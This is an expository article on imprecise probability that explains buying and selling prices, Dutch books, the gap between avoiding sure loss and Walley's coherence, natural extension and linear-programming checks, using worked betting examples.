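# Avoiding sure loss and coherence in imprecise probability: what exploitation arguments support

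## Betting prices, sure loss and Dutch books

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory in which an agent may assign two numbers to an uncertain event instead of the usual one. The lower number is roughly the price the agent would pay for a bet on the event, and the higher is the price it would charge to sell that bet. An agent here is anything that quotes prices and honours them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers and statisticians use these prices to argue about which beliefs are rational. Much of the argument rests on the idea that if an agent's prices break certain rules, an opponent can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that together leave it poorer whatever happens.

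### Gambles and prices

The prices are for gambles, which are uncertain rewards whose size depends on which outcome occurs. Formally, a gamble is a bounded function from the possible outcomes to the real numbers. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. He wins 10,000 euros if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black, so his prize is a gamble. The simplest gambles are bets on an event, which pay 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

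In the general theory, payoffs are in units of utility on a linear scale, which means that each further unit is worth as much to the agent as the one before. Money is often not linear in this way. Someone who owns 1,000 euros may refuse to stake all of it on a fair coin at even odds, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling the money would help, and an observer could not then infer a belief about the coin from the refusal. A linear scale also lets one add bets together, or double or halve them, without changing whether they are worth taking. There are several ways to get close to linearity in practice. Miranda gives Jack 50,000 euros of earlier winnings, so that the new prizes are small beside what he has. The statistician Peter Walley, who developed the theory, made the payments in lottery tickets, since holding twice as many tickets doubles the chance of the prize. Vicig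 and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, point out that the assumption is not very restrictive, because an opponent who can exploit a set of prices can do so with stakes below any cap, and money is nearly linear over small enough sums.

An agent's buying price for a gamble is the highest price such that the agent is willing to buy the gamble at any lower price. It is also called the gamble's lower prevision or, for a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs, the event's lower probability. The selling price, or upper prevision, is the lowest price such that the agent is willing to sell at any higher price. Neither definition specifies whether the agent trades at exactly that price.

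Suppose Jack knows only that the urn holds no black balls. He cannot lose by paying up to 5,000 euros to play. If he paid more, he would lose money if every ball were red, so a cautious Jack sets his buying price at 5,000. After he draws a ball, but before he looks at it, he can also sell the unseen prize to Kate, the runner-up. If he sold it for less than 10,000, he would lose if all the balls were green, so his selling price is 10,000. At 7,000 he is not committed to buying or selling, but he is not committed to staying out either. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, gives the case of an agent who will pay up to 30 cents for a contract worth 1 euro if some proposition is true, and who wants at least 70 cents to sell it. Between those prices the agent has no duty either to trade or to abstain, and other available offers may give it a reason to trade.

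Selling a gamble is equivalent to buying its negative, the gamble with the sign of every payoff reversed. Suppose an agent sells, for 0.7, a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The agent loses 0.3 if it rains and gains 0.7 if it doesn't. Buying the negative of that bet for −0.7 has the same result, because the agent receives 0.7 and owes 1 if it rains. In general, selling a gamble f for μ and buying −f for −μ both leave the agent with μ − f. An agent that treats identical transactions identically must therefore have a selling price for f equal to minus its buying price for −f. For bets on events, the more familiar version uses the opposite event. Paying 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't rain also leaves the agent down 0.3 if it rains and up 0.7 if it doesn't, so the upper probability of rain is 1 minus the lower probability of no rain. Most authors therefore state their results for buying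 prices alone.

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, concedes that trading in gambles is somewhat artificial and uses it to give the numbers a definite meaning. The same numbers are relevant to any decision whose result depends on an unknown fact, even when no one is betting.

### A book against an agent

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. For example, an agent might have a buying price of 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and the same buying price for a bet that pays 1 if it does not. If an opponent sells it both bets at those prices, the agent pays 1.2 and gets back 1, because exactly one of the bets pays out.

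| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Bet on no rain, bought for 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Both bets together | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Strictly, a buying price of 0.6 commits the agent only to buying at prices below 0.6. The agent still loses, because the opponent can charge 0.59 for each bet and make a profit of 0.18. The opponent doesn't need to know anything about the weather to do this.

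Each bet on its own is fair at the agent's own rates. The bet on rain has a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.4 and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.6, so its expected gain is zero, and the same calculation applies to the bet on no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that in the standard books generally, each bet is fair by the agent's own lights, but the bets together guarantee a loss. The two prices are inconsistent with each other, because rain and no rain cannot both be more likely than not.

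The loss counts against the agent's beliefs only under further assumptions. The prices must reflect those beliefs, and the agent must be willing to accept together the bets it would accept singly. Miranda lists the second assumption as a separate principle, that any positive combination of acceptable transactions is itself acceptable. The principle is plausible on a linear utility scale, because an earlier loss does not make the next unit more valuable to the agent. Under these assumptions, the argument establishes that a rational agent avoids sure loss, meaning that no finite combination of transactions it accepts loses at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome.

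Whether the agent can be exploited also depends on the direction of trade. If its two buying prices had both been 0.4, an opponent who sold it both bets would have given it a profit of 0.2. To exploit those prices, the opponent would have to buy both bets from the agent at 0.4 each, and an agent that may quote a separate, higher selling price can refuse.

### Why an agent would quote two prices

The usual reason for quoting two prices is scarce or conflicting evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two coins. An observer has watched a hundred tosses of the first coin, and about half came up heads. The second coin has an unknown bias, and the observer has never seen it tossed. If the observer has to give a single number for each coin, it will probably be 0.5 for both, which hides the difference in evidence. With two prices,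 the observer can quote 0.5 for both buying and selling a bet on heads with the first coin. For the second, the observer can quote a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1, which means declining to bet at any price in between.

Those who prefer single numbers correctly reply that the difference in evidence shows up in how the number changes. One more head hardly shifts a belief based on a hundred tosses, but it may shift a belief about the less familiar coin a good deal. This does not explain why somebody might reasonably prefer to bet on the well-known coin, since the two bets have the same expected value when both probabilities are 0.5. Whether that preference is rational is disputed.

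Conflicting evidence can also widen the gap between the two prices. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads, and an equally reliable one reports that it favours tails, the observer has more evidence than before but may still want a wide gap. A wide gap therefore does not reliably indicate that evidence is scarce.

Sometimes an agent has two prices because of its own limits. Miranda distinguishes an agent that has no preference between two bets, even on reflection, from one that has not managed to work out its preference because it lacks time, a method or computing power. Either may end up with two prices. Critics sometimes object that giving two numbers demands twice the precision of giving one. Walley replies that the numbers may be only safe outer bounds, just as one can place Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 BC without knowing the exact dates.

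Judgements that contain no numbers can still yield separate buying and selling prices. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of someone who knows a little about a football match and judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. Across all the probability assignments that fit these judgements, the probability of a win ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, that of a draw from 1/4 to 1/2, and that of a loss from 0 to 1/3. The ends of each range can serve as the buying and selling prices for a bet on that result. One could choose a single probability for each result, but the judgements would not determine that choice.

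### From de Finetti to Walley

The betting approach was developed independently by Frank Ramsey in Cambridge, in 1926, and by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, whose best-known statement of it dates from 1937. De Finetti's agent names one price for each gamble and must buy or sell at that price, whichever the opponent chooses. He knew that real opinions are less precise than this. In a 1931 essay quoted by Vicig and Seidenfeld, he replaces his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who grades every belief exactly. In 1961 the British statistician Cedric A. B. Smith dropped the single price. His agent quotes one price for betting on an event and another for betting against it, and may decline to bet at prices in between. De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage published objections in 1962. In *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (1977), Smith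 wrote that he had relaxed Savage's own assumptions about rational choice without much effect on the results, and that he knew of no serious challenge to the substance of the theory.

In a 1975 technical report, Peter Williams of the University of Sussex worked out a much fuller theory that covered gambles called off unless some condition holds. No journal published the report until 2007, but de Finetti read it in the 1970s and, as Williams later recalled, found it too close to formal logic for his taste. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) drew this work together and built a general theory of statistics on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, the book is largely responsible for the popularity of the name "imprecise probability".

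### Three meanings of "coherent"

The word "coherent" has had several meanings. For de Finetti, an agent who will buy or sell each bet at a single price is coherent if no combination of those bets is certain to lose. This holds exactly when the prices extend to a single probability function. From here on, "probabilistic coherence" refers to this condition.

Walley's condition is less demanding in one respect, since he allows separate buying and selling prices. He calls an agent coherent if it avoids sure loss and no price it states can be improved by combining its other accepted transactions. He describes avoiding sure loss as "a much weaker requirement than coherence". From here on, "coherence" with no adjective means Walley's condition.

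In writing on the risks of advanced AI, "coherent" usually describes choices. An agent is coherent in this sense if we can describe its choices as maximising expected utility, which means always taking the option with the highest average utility under some probability function. This is called expected-utility representability.

Wheeler's agent, with its buying price of 0.3 and selling price of 0.7, shows how much these conditions differ. Its prices are coherent but not probabilistically coherent, because it has two prices for one bet. Suppose the agent also refuses to buy the bet at 0.4 or sell it at 0.6. On a linear scale, no expected-utility description then fits, since the first refusal requires a probability of at most 0.4 and the second a probability of at least 0.6. Yet nobody can make a Dutch book against those prices. The threat of a Dutch book is nonetheless a standard argument for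 probabilistic coherence, and people have also used the threat of exploitation to defend the other two conditions. If an argument shows only that an agent would lose for certain, which constraints on its prices does it establish?

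## How prices can avoid sure loss and still be incoherent

Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes, a, b or c, will occur. An agent will pay up to 0.30 for a bet on a, 0.30 for a bet on b, and 0.50 for a bet on "a or b". Each bet pays 1 if it wins. No opponent can guarantee a profit by selling the agent these bets, but the prices are still incoherent. A bet on a and a bet on b together pay exactly what a bet on "a or b" pays, yet the agent will spend 0.60 on the pair and refuses to pay more than 0.50 for the single bet.

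### Avoiding sure loss

If the agent buys one unit of each bet at its stated price, its gains are as follows.

| | a occurs | b occurs | c occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a, bought for 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Bet on b, bought for 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Bet on "a or b", bought for 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

An opponent may sell any mixture of these bets. In general, let f₁, …, fₙ be gambles that the agent has priced, let P(fᵢ) be its buying price for fᵢ, and let λᵢ be the number of units of fᵢ that the opponent sells. Each λᵢ can be zero or any positive number, including a fraction. If the outcome is ω, one unit of fᵢ pays fᵢ(ω) and costs P(fᵢ). The agent avoids sure loss if, for every finite choice of gambles and every choice of non-negative λs,

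sup over ω of Σᵢ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The sum Σ is the total gain from the separate purchases, and sup is the supremum, the smallest number that no total exceeds as ω ranges over the outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, the supremum is the largest total, so the condition requires every mixture to have at least one outcome in which the agent does not lose.

The condition is more lenient when there are infinitely many outcomes. A mixture that loses 1/k in the k-th outcome loses in every outcome, but the supremum of its totals is 0, so it does not count as a sure loss. This is because the opponent has to charge slightly less than each buying price. If the loss is at least some fixed amount in every outcome, a small enough discount still leaves a sure loss, but any discount exceeds a loss of 1/k once k is large enough.

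To check the running example, let the opponent sell x units of the bet on a, y units of the bet on b and z units of the bet on "a or b". The agent's total is 0.7x − 0.3y + 0.5z if a occurs, and −0.3x + 0.7y + 0.5z if b occurs. These totals add to 0.4x + 0.4y + z, which is never negative, so they can't both be negative. No mixture therefore loses in every outcome, so the prices avoid sure loss.

Suppose the agent also states a buying price of 0.45 for a bet on c. An opponent can then sell the agent separate bets on a, b and c for 1.05 in total. Exactly one of them pays 1, so the agent loses 0.05 whatever happens. The low price for "a or b" doesn't prevent this loss. The agent would pay only 0.95 for a certain 1 if it bought "a or b" together with c, but the opponent can sell the bets on a and b separately instead.

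### Coherence

Coherence adds one term to the formula. For every finite choice of priced gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ and all non-negative λ₀, λ₁, …, λₙ, it requires that

sup over ω of { Σᵢ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)] − λ₀[f₀(ω) − P(f₀)] } ≥ 0,

where the sum still runs from 1 to n. The new term subtracts the gain from buying λ₀ units of one further gamble, f₀. If λ₀ is zero, the formula reduces to avoiding sure loss.

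In the running example, let the purchases be one unit each of the bets on a and b, and let f₀ be the bet on "a or b". If a occurs, the formula gives 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.10. If b occurs, it gives −0.30 + 0.70 − 0.50 = −0.10. If c occurs, it gives −0.30 − 0.30 + 0.50 = −0.10. The supremum is −0.10, so the prices are incoherent.

No one can take the 0.10 from the agent, because the formula subtracts the agent's purchase of "a or b" without supposing that the agent would sell the bet at 0.50. The agent has agreed only to buy it at prices below 0.50. The negative number means that buying a and b separately leaves the agent 0.10 worse off, in every outcome, than buying "a or b" for 0.50. Since the agent accepts the separate purchases, it should also accept any deal that is at least as good, and buying "a or b" for 0.60 is exactly as good. The same reasoning works for any violation with λ₀ above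 zero. Some combination of accepted purchases leaves the agent no better off, in any outcome, than buying f₀ at a price above P(f₀), so the agent's commitments support a higher price than the one it stated.

De Finetti's agent, which must buy or sell at a single price, would actually lose the 0.10. An opponent could sell it the bets on a and b for a total of 0.60 and buy "a or b" from it for 0.50, and the payouts would cancel. Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions* distinguishes the conditions by which bets they consider. Avoiding sure loss considers only bets in favour of the priced gambles, coherence also allows at most one bet against, and de Finetti's condition allows any number against.

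The coherence test allows only one gamble on the opposite side, so it can miss a sure loss when an agent quotes both buying and selling prices. Miranda constructs four gambles, g₁ to g₄, all priced at zero, for which the prices are coherent as buying prices and also coherent as selling prices. Yet g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − g₄ equals −1 in every outcome, so an agent willing to buy the first pair and sell the second pair for nothing would lose 1 for certain. Testing an agent that quotes both kinds of price requires converting each selling price into a buying price for the negative gamble and testing the whole list together.

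Avoiding sure loss alone permits some strange prices. As Pelessoni and Vicig point out, an agent's buying price for a gamble can be below the gamble's minimum payoff. For example, the agent may refuse to pay more than 0.20 for a gamble certain to pay at least 1. It can also price one gamble below another that never pays more. The agent in the running example could cut its price for "a or b" to 0.10, well below its price for a alone, and still avoid sure loss. Lowering a buying price never creates a sure loss, because it only removes purchases the agent would have made.

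The shortfall can also appear in a selling price. Jack, the game-show contestant, will pay up to 5,000 euros for his prize of 10,000 on green, 5,000 on red and nothing on black. Miranda then offers him a second prize, worth nothing on green, 5,000 on red and 9,000 on black, and Jack decides to sell it only for more than 6,000. Buying the first prize for 5,000 changes his wealth by 5,000 on green, 0 on red and −5,000 on black. Selling the second for 5,000 has the same effect on green and red, but he loses only 4,000 on black. Since Jack accepts the purchase, he ought to be willing to sell at any price above 5,000. No one can make a Dutch book against him, but his selling price is 1,000 euros too high.

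### Natural extension

The natural extension gives the prices that an agent's existing commitments imply. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (De Cooman and Miranda, 2008) describes it as the highest price the agent can be forced to pay for a gamble by combining transactions it is already committed to.

To find this price for a gamble g, start with any mixture of purchases that the agent accepts. If buying g at price s leaves the agent at least as well off in every outcome as that mixture would, the agent should accept this purchase too. For a given mixture, the highest such s is the smallest value, across the outcomes, of g(ω) minus the mixture's gain. It remains to choose the mixture that supports the highest price. In symbols, the natural extension is

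E(g) = sup over λ of inf over ω of { g(ω) − Σᵢ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)] }.

Here inf, the infimum, is the counterpart of sup, and with finitely many outcomes it is the smallest value. The outer supremum ranges over all finite mixtures with non-negative λs. Some of these mixtures give the following results for the bet on "a or b" in the running example.

| Mixture of accepted purchases | Value if a | Value if b | Value if c | Price supported |
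|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on a | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bet on "a or b" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bets on a and b | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No other mixture supports more than 0.60. The weighted average of the three values in any row, with weights of 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for c, is 0.6 − 0.1z, where z is the number of units of the bet on "a or b" in the mixture. The other bets don't affect this average. The smallest value cannot exceed the average, so it cannot exceed 0.6. The natural extension therefore raises the price of "a or b" from 0.50 to 0.60 and leaves the prices of a and b at 0.30.

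It also gives prices for gambles the agent has not considered. A buying price of 0.60 for "a or b" implies a selling price of 0.40 for c, its opposite, which is why a buying price of 0.45 for c produced a sure loss. For gambles with more varied payoffs, the mixture may contain fractions of a bet. In Miranda's example, a third prize pays 2,000 euros on green, 3,000 on red and 4,000 on black, at a point when Jack's buying prices are 5,000 for the first prize and 4,000 for the second. Jack could pay 2,000 for the third prize without risk, but his other prices imply that he should pay up to 2,800. Buying one fifth of the second prize at one fifth of its price changes his wealth by −800 on green, 200 on red and 1,000 on black. Buying the third prize for 2,800 changes it by −800, 200 and 1,200, which is at least as good on every colour. No mixture of his commitments supports a higher price.

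When the stated prices avoid sure loss, the natural extension gives the lowest coherent prices that are at least as high as the stated ones. It matches the stated prices exactly when they are coherent. Other coherent prices may be higher, but they would add commitments that the agent has not made.

If the stated prices incur a sure loss, the natural extension gives every gamble an infinite price. The agent that pays 1.05 for separate bets on a, b and c, for example, loses 0.05 on each set of three, so it loses 10 on 200 sets. Paying 10 for a bet on "a or b" can't leave it worse off than buying those sets, since at worst it loses the 10. By the same argument, 20,000 sets would support a price of 1,000. The number of sets has no limit, so neither does the price of this or any other gamble. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) therefore gives avoiding sure loss an "ancillary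 role" in relation to coherence, as the condition that keeps the natural extension finite.

Lowering prices can also restore coherence. Quaeghebeur, in *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence*, considers the natural extension appropriate when the person who stated the prices gives informed consent to the commitments it adds. Otherwise he suggests correcting prices downwards. His method finds every coherent set of prices that lies at or below the stated prices and has no higher coherent set between it and them. It then gives each gamble the lowest price it has in any of these sets. In the running example, "a or b" stays at 0.50, so the prices of a and b can total at most 0.50. They can be 0.30 and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, or anything in between. The corrected prices are therefore 0.20 for a, 0.20 for b and 0.50 for "a or b". This method also works on prices that incur a sure loss, for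 which the natural extension has no finite answer.

Incoherence alone therefore does not show which price is mistaken. The agent may have priced "a or b" too low, or it may have priced a and b too high. The conclusion that it should pay 0.60 for "a or b" follows only if it stands by its other prices.

### Accepted gambles

Both conditions become simpler if we start with the gambles an agent accepts and derive its prices from them. Walley came to think that sets of desirable gambles might be the best mathematical basis for the whole theory. Buying f for 0.30 means accepting the gamble f − 0.30, so we can write the running example as three gambles, with payoffs in the order a, b, c: (0.70, −0.30, −0.30), (−0.30, 0.70, −0.30) and (0.50, 0.50, −0.50).

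Judgements without numbers can go on the same list. For example, a football fan may think a win at least as likely as a draw, and a draw at least as likely as a loss. The first judgement amounts to accepting a gamble that pays 1 for a win and loses 1 for a draw, with an arbitrarily small bonus added. The second amounts to accepting a similar gamble that pays 1 for a draw and loses 1 for a loss. Two thirds of the first gamble plus one third of the second gives +2/3 for a win, −1/3 for a draw and −1/3 for a loss. This is the same as paying 1/3 for a bet that returns 1 on a win, so the comparisons alone imply a price.

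Let D be the set of gambles that the agent accepts or would accept with any added bonus, however small. Following De Cooman and Miranda, D is coherent if it satisfies five axioms:

1. Reject sure losses: if sup f < 0, then f is not in D.
2. Accept sure gains: if inf f ≥ 0, then f is in D.
3. Scaling: if f is in D and λ > 0, then λf is in D.
4. Addition: if f and g are in D, then f + g is in D.
5. Closure: if f + δ is in D for every δ > 0, then f is in D.

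The second axiom also covers gambles that never lose but may only break even. The scaling and addition axioms depend on the linear utility scale. The closure axiom covers gambles on the boundary, such as a purchase at exactly the buying price. Together, the axioms require the agent to accept any gamble that pays at least as much as an accepted gamble in every outcome, because the difference between the two never loses and the agent can add it to the accepted gamble.

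Each coherent set of prices for all gambles corresponds to exactly one coherent set of gambles D, and the buying price of f is the largest s for which f − s is in D.

The list of three gambles in the running example satisfies the first axiom, because none of them loses in every outcome, but it fails most of the other axioms. It does not contain (1.40, −0.60, −0.60), which is twice its first entry, or (1, 1, 1), which is a sure gain. It also lacks the sum of the gambles on a and b, (0.40, 0.40, −0.60), which amounts to buying "a or b" for 0.60. It satisfies closure only trivially, since no finite list contains f + δ for every positive δ. De Cooman and Miranda remark that one cannot expect a finite list of accepted gambles to be coherent. The natural extension completes the list by adding every gamble that the second to fifth axioms require.

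If a list has not been completed in this way, testing each gamble against the first axiom is not enough. Suppose the agent accepts separate bets on a, b and c at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.45. Each bet can win, but their sum is (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05), a loss of 0.05 whichever outcome occurs. A list avoids sure loss when no non-negative combination of its gambles has a negative supremum, and only such a list has a coherent completion. If a list incurs a sure loss, its completion contains every gamble, which corresponds to the infinite prices.

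An incoherent set of prices differs slightly from an incomplete list of acceptable gambles, however. The list leaves open whether the agent would accept other gambles, whereas a buying price is the most the agent will pay. An agent with a buying price of 0.50 for "a or b" is therefore unwilling to pay, say, 0.55. If the agent means only that it will pay at least 0.50, its statement is incomplete, and the natural extension fills the gap. If 0.50 is its limit, the natural extension contradicts that limit by giving a higher price.

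Some versions of the theory use a stricter first axiom, which rules out any gamble that can lose but never gain, such as one that loses 1 if a occurs and pays nothing otherwise. Accepting this gamble is a partial loss but not a sure loss, because the agent breaks even if b or c occurs.

### Consistent beliefs that are not closed

Logicians draw a similar distinction between consistency and deductive closure. A set of beliefs is consistent if the beliefs don't contradict one another, and deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from them. Someone may believe that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday, but have no belief about whether the museum is closed today. Those beliefs are consistent but not deductively closed. De Cooman and Miranda (2014), in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, set out the correspondence,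 using a slightly stricter condition than avoiding sure loss. The table applies this correspondence to the running example.

| Beliefs | Accepted gambles | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Avoids sure loss | Holds with prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50; fails once c is priced at 0.45 |
| Deductively closed | Coherent | Fails, because 0.50 is below 0.60 |
| Deductive closure | Natural extension | Raises 0.50 to 0.60 |

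The infinite prices also have a counterpart. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, and from a sure loss every price follows.

Propositional logic is a special case of reasoning with gambles. Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, represent the belief that a statement is true as a willingness to pay 1 for a bet that pays 1 if it is true. The agent breaks even if the statement is true and loses 1 if it is false, so it would accept this gamble only if it were practically certain. With the three outcomes used above, believing "a or b" means accepting (0, 0, −1), and believing "b or c" means accepting (−1, 0, 0). Adding them gives (−1, 0, −1), the gamble for believing b, which follows logically from the other two beliefs. If the agent also believes "a or c", it accepts (0, −1, 0),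 and the three gambles add up to (−1, −1, −1). The three beliefs cannot all be true, and the agent loses 1 whatever happens. Coussement and colleagues prove in general that such a list of gambles is consistent exactly when the statements are, and that its natural extension recovers exactly their logical consequences.

Incoherence of this kind is like failing to draw a conclusion from one's beliefs. The beliefs may all be true, and an agent that prices "a or b" at 0.50 has likewise accepted nothing that is certain to lose. Walley calls coherence a normative requirement and thinks it unlikely to describe people's intuitive reasoning accurately. He suggests that weaker conditions, such as avoiding sure loss, may be more useful for describing it.

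### Checking the conditions by linear programming

In 1854 the logician George Boole asked how to decide whether a set of probability judgements is consistent, and how to work out what it implies about new events. *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, by Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, solves both problems for any finite set of conditional judgements by linear programming. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to linear constraints, and can be done with standard software.

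For a finite list of accepted gambles f₁, …, fₙ and finitely many outcomes, the test for sure loss has the λs and one further number, α, as its unknowns. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, write it as follows:

minimise α, subject to Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(ω) ≤ α for every outcome ω, and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The constraints make α at least as large as the combination's best result. Setting everything to zero is always allowed, so the minimum is never above zero. If the minimum is zero, the list avoids sure loss. Otherwise α has no lower limit, because any combination with a sure loss can be scaled up. With c priced at 0.45, one unit each of the bets on a, b and c gives α = −0.05, and a thousand units of each give −50. A computer can therefore stop at the first negative value it finds. Measuring the size of a violation requires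 a limit on the stakes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) caps the total stake at 1 in a version that allows bets in both directions.

Every linear program has a related program called its dual. Here the dual problem is to find probabilities for the outcomes under which no accepted gamble has a negative expected value. In the running example, 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for c meet this condition, and the weights in the earlier average came from these probabilities. With a price of 0.45 for c, no such probabilities exist, because they would have to be at least 0.30, 0.30 and 0.45, which add up to 1.05.

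Coherence takes more work. Quaeghebeur uses one linear program to check for sure loss and then one more for each priced gamble, with that gamble as the subtracted purchase, so the running example needs four. Alternatively, one can first check for sure loss and then compute the natural extension of each stated price, which is also a linear program:

maximise s, subject to g(ω) − s ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)] for every outcome ω, and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

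The prices are coherent if every answer equals the stated price. For the bets on a and b the answer is 0.30, as stated. For "a or b" it is 0.60, which is supported by buying one unit each of the bets on a and b, the amounts given by the λs in the solution.

On small problems, Nakharutai and colleagues found no tangible difference in speed between the three solution methods they compared. On large ones, their improved version of an interior-point method, which moves toward the solution through the inside of the region the constraints allow, was at least three times as fast as the others. Describing every coherent set of prices for a given list of gambles is much harder than checking a single set. In Quaeghebeur's experiments, the time this description took grew roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes but at least exponentially with the number of gambles. Even a single check can become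 large when the bets concern many separate events, because n events can produce as many as 2ⁿ outcomes, and the program needs a constraint for each.

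## The view that exploitation rules out only sure loss

An exploitation argument starts from the premise that a rational agent does not accept trades that are certain to leave it poorer. That premise alone justifies criticising only agents that accept such trades. The agent in the running example, with prices of 0.30 for a, 0.30 for b and 0.50 for "a or b", accepts no such trades, because its only fault is a price that is too low. On this view, the argument supports avoiding sure loss and nothing stronger. Coherence may still be a good requirement, but it needs a different defence.

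### Compatible probabilities

A probability function is compatible with an agent's prices if, for every gamble the agent has priced, the expected payoff under that function is at least the buying price and at most the selling price. Two theorems use this idea to show how far apart the two conditions are:

- Prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one compatible probability exists.
- Prices are coherent exactly when every buying price is the minimum expected payoff of its gamble over all compatible probabilities, and every selling price is the maximum.

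In the running example, probabilities of 0.30 for a, 0.30 for b and 0.40 for c are compatible with the prices, so the prices avoid sure loss. But every compatible probability gives a and b at least 0.30 each, so it gives "a or b" at least 0.60. The stated price of 0.50 is below this minimum, so the prices are incoherent.

Miranda applies the same idea to Jack, the game-show contestant, who will pay up to 5,000 euros for his first prize and 4,000 for the second. Suppose Jack knows that the urn holds ten balls and that he is equally likely to draw any of them. Twelve mixtures of colours are then compatible with his two prices. Each price equals the lowest average value of its prize across these mixtures, so the buying prices are coherent. The first prize is worth 5,000 euros on average when the urn holds five green balls and five black, and the second is worth 4,000 when it holds two green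 and eight red. Jack's selling price of 6,000 euros for the second prize is not coherent, because that prize is worth at most 5,000 on average in any of the mixtures.

It is easy to prove that a compatible probability rules out a sure loss. Let p be a compatible probability, and let the agent buy λᵢ units of each gamble fᵢ at its buying price P(fᵢ). Expected values add up, so the expected gain from the whole combination is

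Σᵢ λᵢ(E[fᵢ] − P(fᵢ)),

where E[fᵢ] is the expected payoff of fᵢ under p. No term is negative, because no λᵢ is negative and E[fᵢ] is at least P(fᵢ). The total is therefore at least zero. A combination that lost at least some amount ε in every outcome would have an expected gain of −ε or less under any probability, so the agent accepts no such combination. The agent need not believe p, or even have thought of it.

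For the other direction, suppose there are finitely many outcomes and treat each gamble as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs. The combinations of purchases that the agent accepts form a cone, a set of points that spreads out from the origin. The gambles that lose in every outcome are the points whose coordinates are all negative. If the agent avoids sure loss, the cone contains none of these points. Both sets are convex, meaning each contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a flat surface through the origin separates them.

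This surface corresponds to a list of weights, one for each outcome. The weighted sum of payoffs is at least zero for every gamble in the cone and at most zero for every gamble that always loses. No weight can be negative, because if the weight on outcome a were negative, a gamble that always lost, but lost a great deal on a and very little elsewhere, would have a positive weighted sum. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities under which no accepted purchase has a negative expected value.

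With two outcomes, the surface is a line. An agent that will pay 0.4 for a bet on rain and 0.4 for a bet on no rain accepts the points (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6). Any probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a line that separates these points from the losing region. If the agent pays 0.6 for each bet, the points are (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4). Their sum, (−0.2, −0.2), lies in the losing region, so no line separates the two points from that region.

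Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, apply this argument to agents that may quote separate buying and selling prices. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) proves a closely related theorem using a procedure that always terminates and that produces the losing combination of bets if the required probabilities do not exist. The theorem about coherence follows because a gamble's natural extension equals its minimum expected payoff over the compatible probabilities.

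### Irregular prices that no one can exploit

When an agent prices every gamble, coherence amounts to three rules, which Miranda and Wheeler both list. The price of a gamble must be at least its lowest payoff. Multiplying a gamble's payoffs by a positive number must multiply its price by the same number. The price of a sum of gambles must be at least the sum of their prices. An agent can break all three rules and still avoid sure loss, as the prices in this table show.

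| Gamble | Buying price | Expected payoff if a, b and c have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 if a | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 if b | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 if "a or b" | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 if a | 0.50 | 0.60 |

This agent underprices a certain 1, raises its price by less than double when the prize on a doubles, and will pay only 0.20 for "a or b" but 0.60 for separate bets on a and b. Yet none of its prices is above the expected payoff in the last column, so one probability is compatible with all of them, and no opponent can guarantee a profit. Selling prices can be just as strange. An agent that asks 1.50 for a bet that never pays more than 1 will find no buyers, so it won't lose anything.

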